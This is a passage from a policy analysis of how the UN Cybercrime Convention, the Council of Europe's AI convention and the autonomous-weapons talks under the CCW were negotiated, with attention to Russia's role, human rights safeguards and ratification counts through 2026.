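| Safeguards | National law must protect human rights adequately | Fewer references to human rights and no new grounds for refusing requests | A general human rights clause, a list of safeguards and a right to refuse requests that aim at persecution |

Russia failed most clearly on offences, but it did get some of the language it wanted. Its delegation disliked the word "cybercrime", though the 2016 draft had used it, and preferred "information and communications technology", a broader term that can include radio and television. The compromise was a short title, United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, with a long subtitle that contains Russia's phrase.

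It is harder to say which side prevailed on the evidence chapter. *The Final Call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that most governments agreed early on to share evidence of a wide range of crimes. Canada and New Zealand led the effort to narrow that range but could not find enough support. The majority, which broadly agreed with Russia on this subject, therefore got what it wanted. But the final scope is no wider than Budapest's. The main difference is that Budapest's parties examine a country's laws before admitting it, whereas any UN member may join the UN convention.

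### Iran's seven votes

Human rights safeguards remained in dispute until the last day. Article 6(2), which grew out of a Canadian proposal, bars interpreting the convention as permitting the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression, conscience and assembly. India wanted to replace "suppression" with "restriction", Egypt wanted to remove the list of rights, and Iraq wanted to delete the paragraph. Russia, Iran and Cuba complained that the text referred to human rights too often and covered too few crimes, according to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*.

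In the final hours of the negotiations, in August 2024, Iran demanded a series of votes on deleting these provisions. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo count seven, and note that no earlier UN negotiation on a crime treaty had needed a vote. On article 6(2), 23 states voted for deletion and 102 against, with 26 abstentions. Iran would have needed 84 of the 125 votes cast. India, Jordan and Sudan voted with Iran, while China and Turkey abstained. Only 11 states voted to delete article 24, which lists the safeguards for police powers. Another 25, this time including Russia, China, India, Nigeria and Venezuela, voted to delete a clause that lets a state refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish someone for their religion, ethnic origin or political opinions.

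Under a consensus rule, Iran alone could have forced the other states to choose between the human rights clause and the treaty. Iran lost every vote, then did not object when the committee adopted the whole text. Russia did not object either, and dissociated itself only from the title. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024.

### What the critics said, and the reply

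Rights groups and technology companies, which often disagree about privacy, both opposed the text. Much of their criticism concerned the evidence chapter, which requires states to help collect electronic evidence of any serious crime. The convention defines serious crimes by the length of the prison sentence, and each government sets its own sentences. A government that punishes insults to the president with five years in prison has therefore made them a serious crime under the convention. *The UN General Assembly and the Fight Against the Cybercrime Treaty* (2024), by the American digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, urged governments to reject the treaty, arguing that it makes police powers mandatory but lets each state decide how to apply safeguards such as review by a judge. The UN's human rights office made much the same objection to article 24.

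The UN convention's safeguards are also weaker than those of the Budapest Convention, on which the drafters modelled them. Both refer to national law, but only Budapest adds that this law must protect rights adequately and names the human rights treaties that apply.

Companies raised more practical worries. The articles on illegal access contain no exemption for researchers who break into systems to find and report flaws, although a later article on prevention includes approving language about their legitimate work. The article on fraud covers deception that makes a person do something they would not otherwise have done, even if that person loses no money or property. Microsoft warned that police could use a provision on people who know how a system works to make a travelling engineer reveal how to get into critical infrastructure. Walker and Oliveira add that the chapter on technical assistance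 offers police help with collecting data but includes no training for judges on how to supervise the police.

Western governments that supported the UN convention mainly pointed to article 24 as a crucial protection against abuse, and many saw article 6(2) as an innovation because no earlier UN crime treaty had such a clause. They can also refuse a request for cooperation that would harm their sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Some of the critics' complaints apply to the Budapest Convention too, which gives police equally broad powers and allows secret orders to companies.

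This reply is fairly convincing when Moscow sends a request to Paris, because a French authority can refuse it. It offers little reassurance to an exile whose emails are stored in a country friendly to the government looking for him. Two such governments could cooperate without a treaty, but the convention gives them a legal basis, a standard procedure and UN training.

EFF thinks the negotiators deliberately left so much to national law so that states with very different standards could agree. That resembles Gilligan's answer to the trade-off between breadth and depth, which is to let reluctant states join with lighter obligations while the others keep stricter ones. This approach works less well here than in his example of pollution, because cooperation between two states with weak safeguards can harm people who live in neither.

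### How much Russia won

*The Hanoi Convention* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, calls the treaty a major win for Moscow and describes it as Russian-drafted. The claim about drafting is wrong for most of the text. Seger finds that the offences, investigative powers and cooperation rules come from the Budapest Convention, and concludes that Russia did not get the treaty it wanted. Pavlova and colleagues take a middle position, that Russia won on procedure but lost on substance.

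Their view fits the evidence best, with two qualifications. The first is that Russia did make some substantive gains. The convention has no equivalent of article 32(b) or of the tools that Budapest's parties agreed on in 2022, which let police request some customer data directly from foreign companies. States therefore keep control over evidence in their territory, which was Russia's original demand. Sukumar and Basu (2024), in *Back to the territorial state*, a study of the Russian and Chinese proposals, argue that the two governments also wanted rules that would hamper Western intelligence operations and tighten state control over companies and campaign groups. The negotiators rejected several of these proposals.

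Russia's campaign also strengthened the treaty it had hoped to replace. More than ten countries, including Brazil and Nigeria, joined the Budapest Convention during the UN talks. Pavlova and colleagues explain that joining no longer looked like taking sides against a UN treaty. Some of these countries had applied before the talks began, so the UN process cannot account for all of the growth.

It also mattered that like-minded states already had their own treaty, the Budapest Convention. They had used it for twenty years and could offer its text to a much larger group that included their main opponent. Few other areas of technology already have such a treaty.

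### Ninety-six signatures, three ratifications

Vietnam hosted the signing ceremony in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025, and 72 parties signed, including Russia, China, Britain, France and the EU as a body. Only four more had signed by May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*), but by November the total was 96. One likely reason for the increase is that states may sign only until 31 December 2026, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), the convention's secretariat. After that a state can still accede, but accession binds it straight away, without the noncommittal first step of a signature.

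The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force and has three, from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. The threshold was a compromise between Mexico's proposal of 60 and Russia's of 30. Three in a year is slow but not hopeless, since the UN convention on organized crime, which also needed 40, took almost three years to enter into force and now has 192 parties.

The first three parties have limited what they accepted. Qatar excluded the articles on child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, citing Islamic law and its own values, so it has taken on eight of the eleven offences. Vietnam declared that it would carry out the convention under its own constitution and law, on the basis of agreements with other states. All three rejected the clause that lets other parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice. The clause had interested some lawyers because, as Just Security's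 *The UN Cybercrime Convention* explains, it might allow states to sue Russia over cyber operations, but Russia could opt out too. Its government plans to submit the convention to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations whose content was still unknown in August.

The United States has not signed. It sent officials to the committee's January 2026 session only as observers, and Pavlova and colleagues expect it neither to sign nor to ratify. Its absence matters much more than one missing signature among 96 suggests, because most of the electronic evidence that police anywhere need is under the jurisdiction of the United States and a handful of its allies. Many allies have signed, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two thirds of the EU's members (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Without the United States, however, a developing country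 that wants data from an American company will still do better under the Budapest Convention. Washington has also cut its funding for cyber training abroad, and other donors have not replaced it.

### Rules for a conference and plans for a protocol

Once the convention is in force, a Conference of the States Parties will review how governments use it. The committee met in Vienna from 26 to 30 January 2026 to draft the conference's rules of procedure, but failed to settle them because of a dispute over rules 16 and 17, on the participation of non-governmental organizations. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes disagreements over how long accreditation should last, when organizations may speak and whether they may mention the situation in a particular country. If they may not, a campaigner could not tell the conference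 that a government was using the treaty against journalists.

Pavlova and colleagues blame the deadlock largely on Russian obstinacy and welcome Western governments' refusal to accept a poor compromise. The committee's chair, however, said that cybercriminals were "cheering". Nobody used the two-thirds voting rule to settle the matter. A narrow win would have been of little use to either side, since each needs the other to ratify.

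The second unfinished matter is Russia's list of crimes. As part of the 2024 bargain, the General Assembly told the committee to negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty attached to the convention, to cover further offences "as appropriate". The committee is due to take this up in Vienna from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026).

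Russia's draft protocol covers terrorism, extremism, public disorder and the encouragement of suicide, and has a catch-all clause for other intentional acts that use technology and cause substantial harm. It would also let police conduct electronic surveillance and work undercover online. Grigory Lukyantsev, a senior Russian Foreign Ministry official, said in November that Russia also wanted to include the "rehabilitation of Nazism", according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ (*Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе*, 2026). Under Russian law, this offence includes spreading false information about Soviet conduct in the Second World War. China's proposal would criminalize the deliberate spread of false information with AI, and could make advertising and payment companies liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services.

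The opponents take different positions. Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States argued the talks were premature because the convention is untested and not in force. The EU accepts the discussion but wants evidence of gaps and narrowly defined offences. Britain would first ask whether the convention is insufficient and then whether other treaties already fill the gap. Brazil wants to deal with online violence against women and children, and several African and Asian countries have a serious problem with organized online fraud. A protocol on fraud alone might attract wide support, and Russia could try to add its own offences to it.

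Russia faces a higher barrier than it did in 2019. The conference can consider a protocol for adoption only when the convention has at least 60 parties, and if consensus fails, adoption requires two thirds of the parties present and voting. Only states that ratify the convention can vote. Western governments that doubt its value therefore have to weigh their doubts against the effect of staying out, because each one that does not ratify makes it easier for the remaining parties to reach two thirds.

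## The Council of Europe's AI convention after Russia's expulsion

The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, a few weeks before its committee negotiating an AI treaty first met. The treaty, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding international treaty on AI. It fell well short of what the committee's predecessor had planned while Russia was still a member. If the least willing state limits what a group can agree, Russia's expulsion should have led to a more ambitious treaty, but the governments that weakened the text were ones that wanted a treaty.

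### How Russia's membership ended

Ten Western European states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU states are among its 46 members. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which a court in Strasbourg enforces. Governments take the main decisions in the Committee of Ministers, and a Parliamentary Assembly of national legislators advises them.

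Under Article 7 of the Council's Statute, a member may withdraw, but a notice given in March takes effect only at the end of the year. Under Article 8, the Committee of Ministers may suspend a member that has seriously violated its basic obligations, and may then end its membership without its consent. Most international organizations have no such power, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Question of Expelling Recalcitrant Member States* (2022), and the Committee had never used it before expelling Russia.

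The Committee of Ministers suspended Russia's rights of representation on 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion began. The suspension also covered the committees in which government experts draft treaties (ECHR Blog, 2022). On 15 March the Assembly unanimously concluded that Russia could no longer be a member, and Russia gave notice of withdrawal the same day. *Resolution CM/Res(2022)2* (Council of Europe, 2022) ended Russia's membership on 16 March under the Article 8 procedure, before that notice took effect.

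### Russia in the preparatory committee

The Council set up an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence in September 2019 to work out what a legal framework might contain. Russia took part as a full member, and its delegates in the working groups came from several ministries, a government research centre and a Moscow technical university.

In October 2021, one working group unanimously approved two chapters, one on assessing the impact of AI systems and one on their use in the public sector. After the meeting, the Russian representative told the secretariat that his delegation could not support either chapter, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021). The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) on another group's November meeting lists Russian reservations on five passages. These covered technology with both civilian and military uses, examples of AI systems that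 states might ban, environmental sustainability, a reference to the public-sector chapter, and the independence of national supervisory bodies.

The full committee then adopted its blueprint unanimously in December 2021. Russia only attached a statement, in which it asked for the two chapters to be read consistently with the others and said it saw no evident need for a separate instrument on the public sector (Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021)).

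The blueprint, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), was fairly ambitious. It recommended a binding treaty covering both public bodies and private companies. The treaty would allow bans on systems that pose an unacceptable risk, possibly including social scoring and biometric mass surveillance. With some exceptions, people would have a right to human review of decisions that public authorities made about them using AI. The committee left open whether the treaty should cover national security.

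### Votes and signatures

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which negotiated the convention, held ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024. The 46 member states had votes, and the EU and 11 non-member states also took part. JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) lists the non-member states as Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Russia, China and India were absent.

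Hoxtell (2025) gives the fullest account of the talks in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, based largely on anonymous interviews, and concludes that the European Commission and the United States dominated the negotiations. The Commission, which negotiated for all EU members, deliberately slowed the talks until it had a mandate in November 2022, because the EU was still arguing over its own AI Act. Serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023.

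The United States had no vote, but the other governments badly wanted its signature, which made it a pivotal party in Underdal's sense. The Biden administration hoped to agree with like-minded democracies on how governments should use AI, and saw the treaty as useful in its rivalry with China. But Congress had passed no general AI law, so American negotiators could promise little beyond what federal agencies were already doing.

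### Private companies

The Commission wanted the treaty to apply to companies by default, with a right for states to opt out. The United States wanted companies excluded unless a state opted in, and would accept binding rules only for public bodies and firms working on their behalf. Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain took its side, and by January 2024 all five were threatening not to sign a treaty that covered companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). Britain was the only one of the five with a vote.

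Germany, France, Spain and at least five other EU governments did not fully back the Commission because they thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text. The AI Act would bind companies in their countries whatever the treaty required, so they had little to lose from a weak treaty.

A draft from December 2023 still included an option that treated public and private actors alike, alongside two milder ones. Later versions had an opt-out clause, but the drafting group settled on a different approach at the very end. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, the Icelandic legislator who wrote the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), complained that the plenary had no time to debate it meaningfully.

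The Council of Europe (2024) opened the treaty for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Article 3 applies the treaty's obligations in full to "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Ævarsdóttir called this an à la carte system. She would have accepted an opt-out with strict conditions, because companies would then have been covered unless a government openly exempted them. Hoxtell thinks the United States valued the final wording because it could sign without publicly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

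### National security

On national security, the two sides reversed roles, with the United States seeking broader coverage than the EU. The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had exempted only military uses, but EU governments insisted on exempting national security as well. They then gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. American officials argued that, without this coverage, a government that uses AI to repress its citizens could join the treaty and continue doing so in the name of security. They gave way when the EU and some other states refused to change their position.

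Parties need not apply the treaty to AI activities that protect their national security. The text adds an understanding that such activities are "conducted in a manner consistent with applicable international law", a phrase civil society groups counted as a gain. The treaty also excludes national defence. This was never in doubt, because the Council's Statute keeps defence out of its work.

Ævarsdóttir could not accept the security exemption. The European Convention on Human Rights already applies to security services, which may interfere with rights only where the law provides for it and the interference is necessary and proportionate. She proposed the same test for AI. The Assembly's opinion was only advisory, and the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 with the exemption in place.

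### The closed drafting group

Researchers, companies and campaign groups had worked alongside governments in the preparatory committee. In the negotiations, 68 of their representatives could attend the plenary meetings, but only states and the EU could join the drafting group. The United States had asked for this restriction so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv, a Brussels news site, reported that the committee never formally approved the American proposal, but the secretariat recorded it in the minutes as a decision (Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence*).

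Governments defended the closed group as faster and more candid, and positions had indeed been leaking. But the group's papers were also secret, so campaigners could not show drafts to their own members before commenting. ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) points out that even other Council of Europe bodies were shut out. The groups that protested still won some points, including a duty to assess the impact of AI systems on human rights.

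Hoxtell found that companies' attendance fell considerably after the committee released a working draft in July 2023. They had seen that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them.

### The treaty beside the blueprint

| Subject | Blueprint, 2021 | Treaty, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered like public bodies | Each party chooses how to deal with them |
| National security | Left open | Exempt |
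| Bans | The treaty should make them possible, with examples | Each party assesses for itself whether it needs any |
| Human review of official decisions | A right, with exceptions | Not mentioned in the article on safeguards |
| Form of the main provisions | Some individual rights, some duties for states | Mostly principles, which states carry out in their own way |

Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reported in early 2024 that provisions on health and the environment had also disappeared from the drafts. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had helped run the preparatory work, acknowledged that the result fell short of the expectations the blueprint had raised.

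The comparison is slightly unfair to the negotiators. The blueprint was a set of non-binding recommendations, so governments could easily approve it. The United States, Canada and Japan had also been observers in the preparatory committee, and their objections hardened once they faced a text they might have to ratify. Some of the decline would probably have happened whichever states took part.

The United States and its partners loosened the rules on companies, and the EU's governments secured the exemption for national security, so none of the main changes can be attributed to Russia.

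No one can know what Russia would have done had it stayed, but its 2021 reservations suggest that it would have resisted strong supervisory bodies and any list of banned uses. On national security, it might have agreed with the EU. Russia could also have been outvoted, since the Committee of Ministers can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and could then have declined to sign, as it did with the Budapest Convention.

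Russia's absence may have affected who took part more than what they agreed. An American administration that wanted a pact among democracies would have found the project less attractive if Russia had been involved. The absence also made some wording easier to propose. The December 2023 draft included a preamble option condemning the use of AI "by some States for repressive purposes", which a Russian delegation would surely have fought. The Council of Europe also lost Russia's budget contribution, so it now has less money to look after the treaty.

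### Twenty-one signatures, one ratification

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect three months after the fifth, so it cannot be in force before 2027. The EU joined on behalf of its 27 states, so in practice the three member ratifications will have to come from the other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not.

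Five of the 11 non-member states that negotiated the convention have signed it. The United States and Israel signed on the first day, Canada and Japan in February 2025, and Uruguay that September. Hoxtell considers American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump.

Signatories have already made different choices under Article 3. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act, and Norway also chose to apply them to companies. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" instead. It also declared that the treaty will not apply in Russian-occupied territory until Ukraine regains control there.

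Defenders of the text say that its flexibility made these signatures possible. A treaty that covered all companies would probably have lost the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel, and become little more than an international version of the AI Act. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* likewise notes that human rights treaties with more rigid terms often attract fewer ratifications.

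By Downs and colleagues' measure, though, the treaty was shallow for both of its main drafters. The EU would comply by applying its own law, and the United States accepted duties that matched an executive order already in force. President Trump has since rescinded that order, so ratifying would now require more of the United States than signing did. The treaty would require the most of states with no AI legislation, such as Uruguay, which would have to offer remedies to people harmed by official AI systems and set up bodies to supervise those systems.

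Negotiators also gave up more than they needed to for signatures from outside the Council of Europe. Campaigners told the US secretary of state that Washington could claim an exception for itself instead of asking every other country to give up safeguards. Gilligan makes a similar argument, that a reluctant state can join on lighter terms without lightening everyone else's. Article 3 lets states impose strict rules on companies, but it sets no common default, so a party that does little is harder to single out.

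Whether the defenders are right depends on what happens after ratification, and so far no state outside Europe has ratified. Their best precedent is the Budapest Convention, which was also written in general terms and which its parties have kept developing. The AI treaty provides for a similar conference of its parties, and each party must report to it within two years on how it deals with companies, among other things. A new Council committee on digital technologies has looked after the treaty since April 2026. Once the treaty is in force, the conference will write its own rules, so the first states to ratify will decide how much the reports must disclose. Hoxtell expects them to face the same problem as the negotiators, since strict reporting requirements could make the treaty more effective but also deter states that have not yet joined.

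## Autonomous weapons: a consensus forum and the routes around it

The Council of Europe expelled Russia and then wrote an AI treaty without it. Governments that want rules for autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention, have not been able to exclude Russia this way. They mostly negotiate under a UN arms treaty that works by consensus and has no procedure for expelling a member. Russia has often used its veto there since it invaded Ukraine. But Russia also opposed binding rules before the war, and the United States has opposed them too, so the war explains only part of the deadlock.

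### The weapons convention

Governments adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Members add protocols to this framework, each on one kind of weapon. The five protocols so far, the latest from 2003, cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Members banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, so people who want early limits on autonomous weapons often cite that protocol as a precedent.

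Each protocol binds only the states that join it. The convention has 128 parties, but only 111 had joined the laser protocol by May 2026, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). A state that dislikes a proposed protocol could therefore let the others adopt it and stay out. But in practice members decide everything by consensus, including the agenda, so a state that objects to a protocol can prevent the talks from starting. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office writes that consensus "has gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes her with approval. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his newsletter followed the 2026 talks closely.

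Members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016. The group is open to every party, unlike the UN's cyber groups of the same name. Swissinfo notes that by 2019 members had agreed on 11 principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. At a review conference in December 2021, many governments wanted to start negotiating binding rules. Russia, the United States and India were among those that refused, and members agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022.

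### Talks without an agenda

The expert group met in Geneva on 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russian troops entered Ukraine. Russia objected to the agenda, and nobody could overrule it. The delegates moved into informal meetings, where they could discuss any topic but not make decisions. After the year's last session, in July, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which monitors compliance with the laws of war, urged governments in *Autonomous weapons* (2022) to take immediate steps towards treaty negotiations. The group's members agreed only to another ten days of talks in 2023.

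States then began regularly using procedure to delay the talks. The *CCW Report*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the meetings, describes states refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, blocking observers and insisting on informal sessions. It suggests that these tactics may be why few delegations wanted to chair the 2026 review conference.

In November 2023 members still gave the group a longer mandate of three years, its first of that length, to draw up the elements of an instrument without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Members hoped for a result by the end of 2025, according to the Government of the Netherlands, whose ambassador chaired the group. The group finished in September 2026.

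### Votes in New York

In 2023 supporters of a treaty took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where Russia has no veto. The ICRC (2024) reported that 164 states backed a resolution proposed by Austria and 43 co-sponsors. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, has voted on a similar text each autumn since.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
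|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against |

The full Assembly votes again in December, with slightly different attendance. It passed the first three resolutions with 152, 166 and 164 votes in favour.

The texts became more demanding. In 2023 states asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2024 they arranged two days of consultations in New York, open to states outside the CCW. On 29 October 2026 they called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Belarus, North Korea and Israel joined the United States and Russia in voting against, and China abstained.

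The United States voted for the first two resolutions under Biden and against the next two under Trump. The stronger wording of the later resolutions may explain some of the change, but probably not much, because the American position was also moving in Geneva. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) cites a senior diplomat who said that the position had hardened over the six months to September 2026.

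The number of states supporting the resolutions has barely changed since 2023. The resolutions refer the subject back to the CCW in Geneva, where four of the five opponents are members and can block agreement. The General Assembly could start a treaty negotiation by majority vote, as it did on cybercrime, but the sponsors have not asked it to.

### Summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea opened another route in February 2023 with a summit on responsible military AI in The Hague, separate from the civilian AI safety summits that began later that year. Because of the war in Ukraine, the hosts did not invite Russia. They did not need consensus, since each government could choose whether to endorse the closing text.

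| Summit | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The Hague text was a modest call to use military AI responsibly. The Seoul text went further and included a passage on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, Spain, 85 states attended and 35 endorsed 20 non-binding principles, such as clear chains of command, human responsibility for AI weapons, and testing. The principles added little to what a well-run army would already do.

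The number of governments supporting the summits fell by about 40 percent, even though the summits had no vetoes and Russia did not take part. They lost their largest supporter because of the change of government in Washington, and strained relations between the United States and Europe made some other governments hesitate to sign anything jointly. The Dutch defence minister compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear binding themselves while their adversaries do not.

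### The treaties made without the great powers

Governments have gone outside the CCW to write a treaty before. In 1996 its members tightened the protocol on mines but did not ban antipersonnel mines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised his allies by inviting all governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 and sign a ban. Only states that supported a ban could take full part in the drafting, and the final conference could decide by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula. The other states refused, and 122 states signed the treaty without the United States.

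Ten years later, states took the same route to ban cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. After the CCW's members failed to agree in 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway invited willing states to Oslo. They adopted a text in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 states signed it in Oslo that December. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of both treaties.

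Members of the Ottawa treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty's effect on non-members is harder to measure. Legal trade in antipersonnel mines has almost stopped and many former producers have given them up, but the United States had already banned its own exports in 1992, so the treaty did not cause that ban. In 2014 Washington said it would follow the treaty's main rules everywhere except Korea. It reversed this policy in 2020, restored it in 2022, and then sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, a treaty member, in late 2024. The record on cluster munitions is similar. Weeks after the Dublin conference, the Pentagon promised to give up its least reliable types by 2018, but it dropped the promise in 2017 and supplied the weapons to Ukraine from 2023. Russia has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine. So the treaties influenced American policy when they were easy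 to follow, but much less once the United States was supplying a large war.

The cluster munitions treaty also affected later negotiations in the CCW, the forum its founders had left. In 2011 the United States, with support from other large military powers, proposed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only older cluster munitions. About 50 states, most of them members of the stricter Oslo treaty, used the CCW's consensus rule to block it because it would have given legal approval to the newer weapons.

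The Ottawa treaty's weakness showed in 2025, when Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, announced that they would leave. Their withdrawals had taken effect by February 2026. The five argued that the treaty restricted them while Russia, which never joined, was free to lay mines. A withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war, so Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, a step the text does not provide for. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in. Only five of more than 160 members left, but they include nearly every member that expects it might have to fight Russia. In March 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) mentioned the withdrawals as part of the difficult background to the talks on autonomous weapons.

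### The review conference of November 2026

By 2026 the expert group had a text to build on. Its September report says that armed forces should use autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the time and area of an attack, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. It also says that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the ICRC found that the group had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war and had agreed on no prohibitions. The group had dropped a proposed ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, despite broad support for it.

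The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and immediately met a dispute over the war in Ukraine. The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion. Russia would accept the agenda only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day, in a "non-politicised manner", and if any member could end the slot by complaining. Two smaller CCW meetings had collapsed over this demand the week before. The United States sided with the Europeans. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported on the opening day that the dispute had disrupted the conference. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and they worked out the main decision behind closed doors.

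The substantive dispute was about what the expert group should write next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a two-year version. Halfway through the week, 98 governments were in favour of or open to binding rules, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty.

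The United States argued for a non-binding document, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. American officials also said that autonomy, properly used, could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons and that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests.

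| Mandate | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Proposal by seven states | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peruvian chair's proposal | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument, legal force undecided | 2028 | 10 a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed in the final days. By Thursday evening the key parts of the Peruvian proposal were in brackets. On Friday the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, the experts would "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its delegates were said to lack instructions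 from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three the experts would "elaborate" the instrument instead, and the draft no longer included the prohibitions and restrictions.

The experts must now write the instrument by consensus and recommend to the members' 2028 meeting whether it should become a binding protocol. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal that year. The ICRC (2026) regretted that members had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

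### Whether the outside routes helped

Supporters of a treaty intended the General Assembly votes to put pressure on the consensus forum. In a June 2026 paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to stress the urgency of negotiations in a First Committee resolution and then launch them at the review conference. Some of the timing is consistent with the pressure having worked. Members granted the three-year mandate in November 2023, about two weeks after the first vote, and the new mandate moves from listing elements to writing an instrument. But the old mandates were expiring in both years, so members had to make a decision regardless of the votes.

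American behaviour is slightly better evidence. Washington formally approached at least six governments about the September draft, according to Le Poidevin, and in November it offered its own instrument with a date attached. This suggests it cared about being outvoted 163 to 5, since it could have simply said no. But its five-year plan would also have kept the subject out of a treaty until the 2030s.

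The final wording suggests the opposite. The Assembly had asked for "negotiations" three weeks earlier, and Russia got that word removed. The American position hardened in the years when outside pressure was strongest, and a change of president explains this better than anything that happened in New York or The Hague. On this evidence, outside pressure at most helped keep the Geneva talks going and gave them a deadline. It did not change what the United States or Russia would accept.

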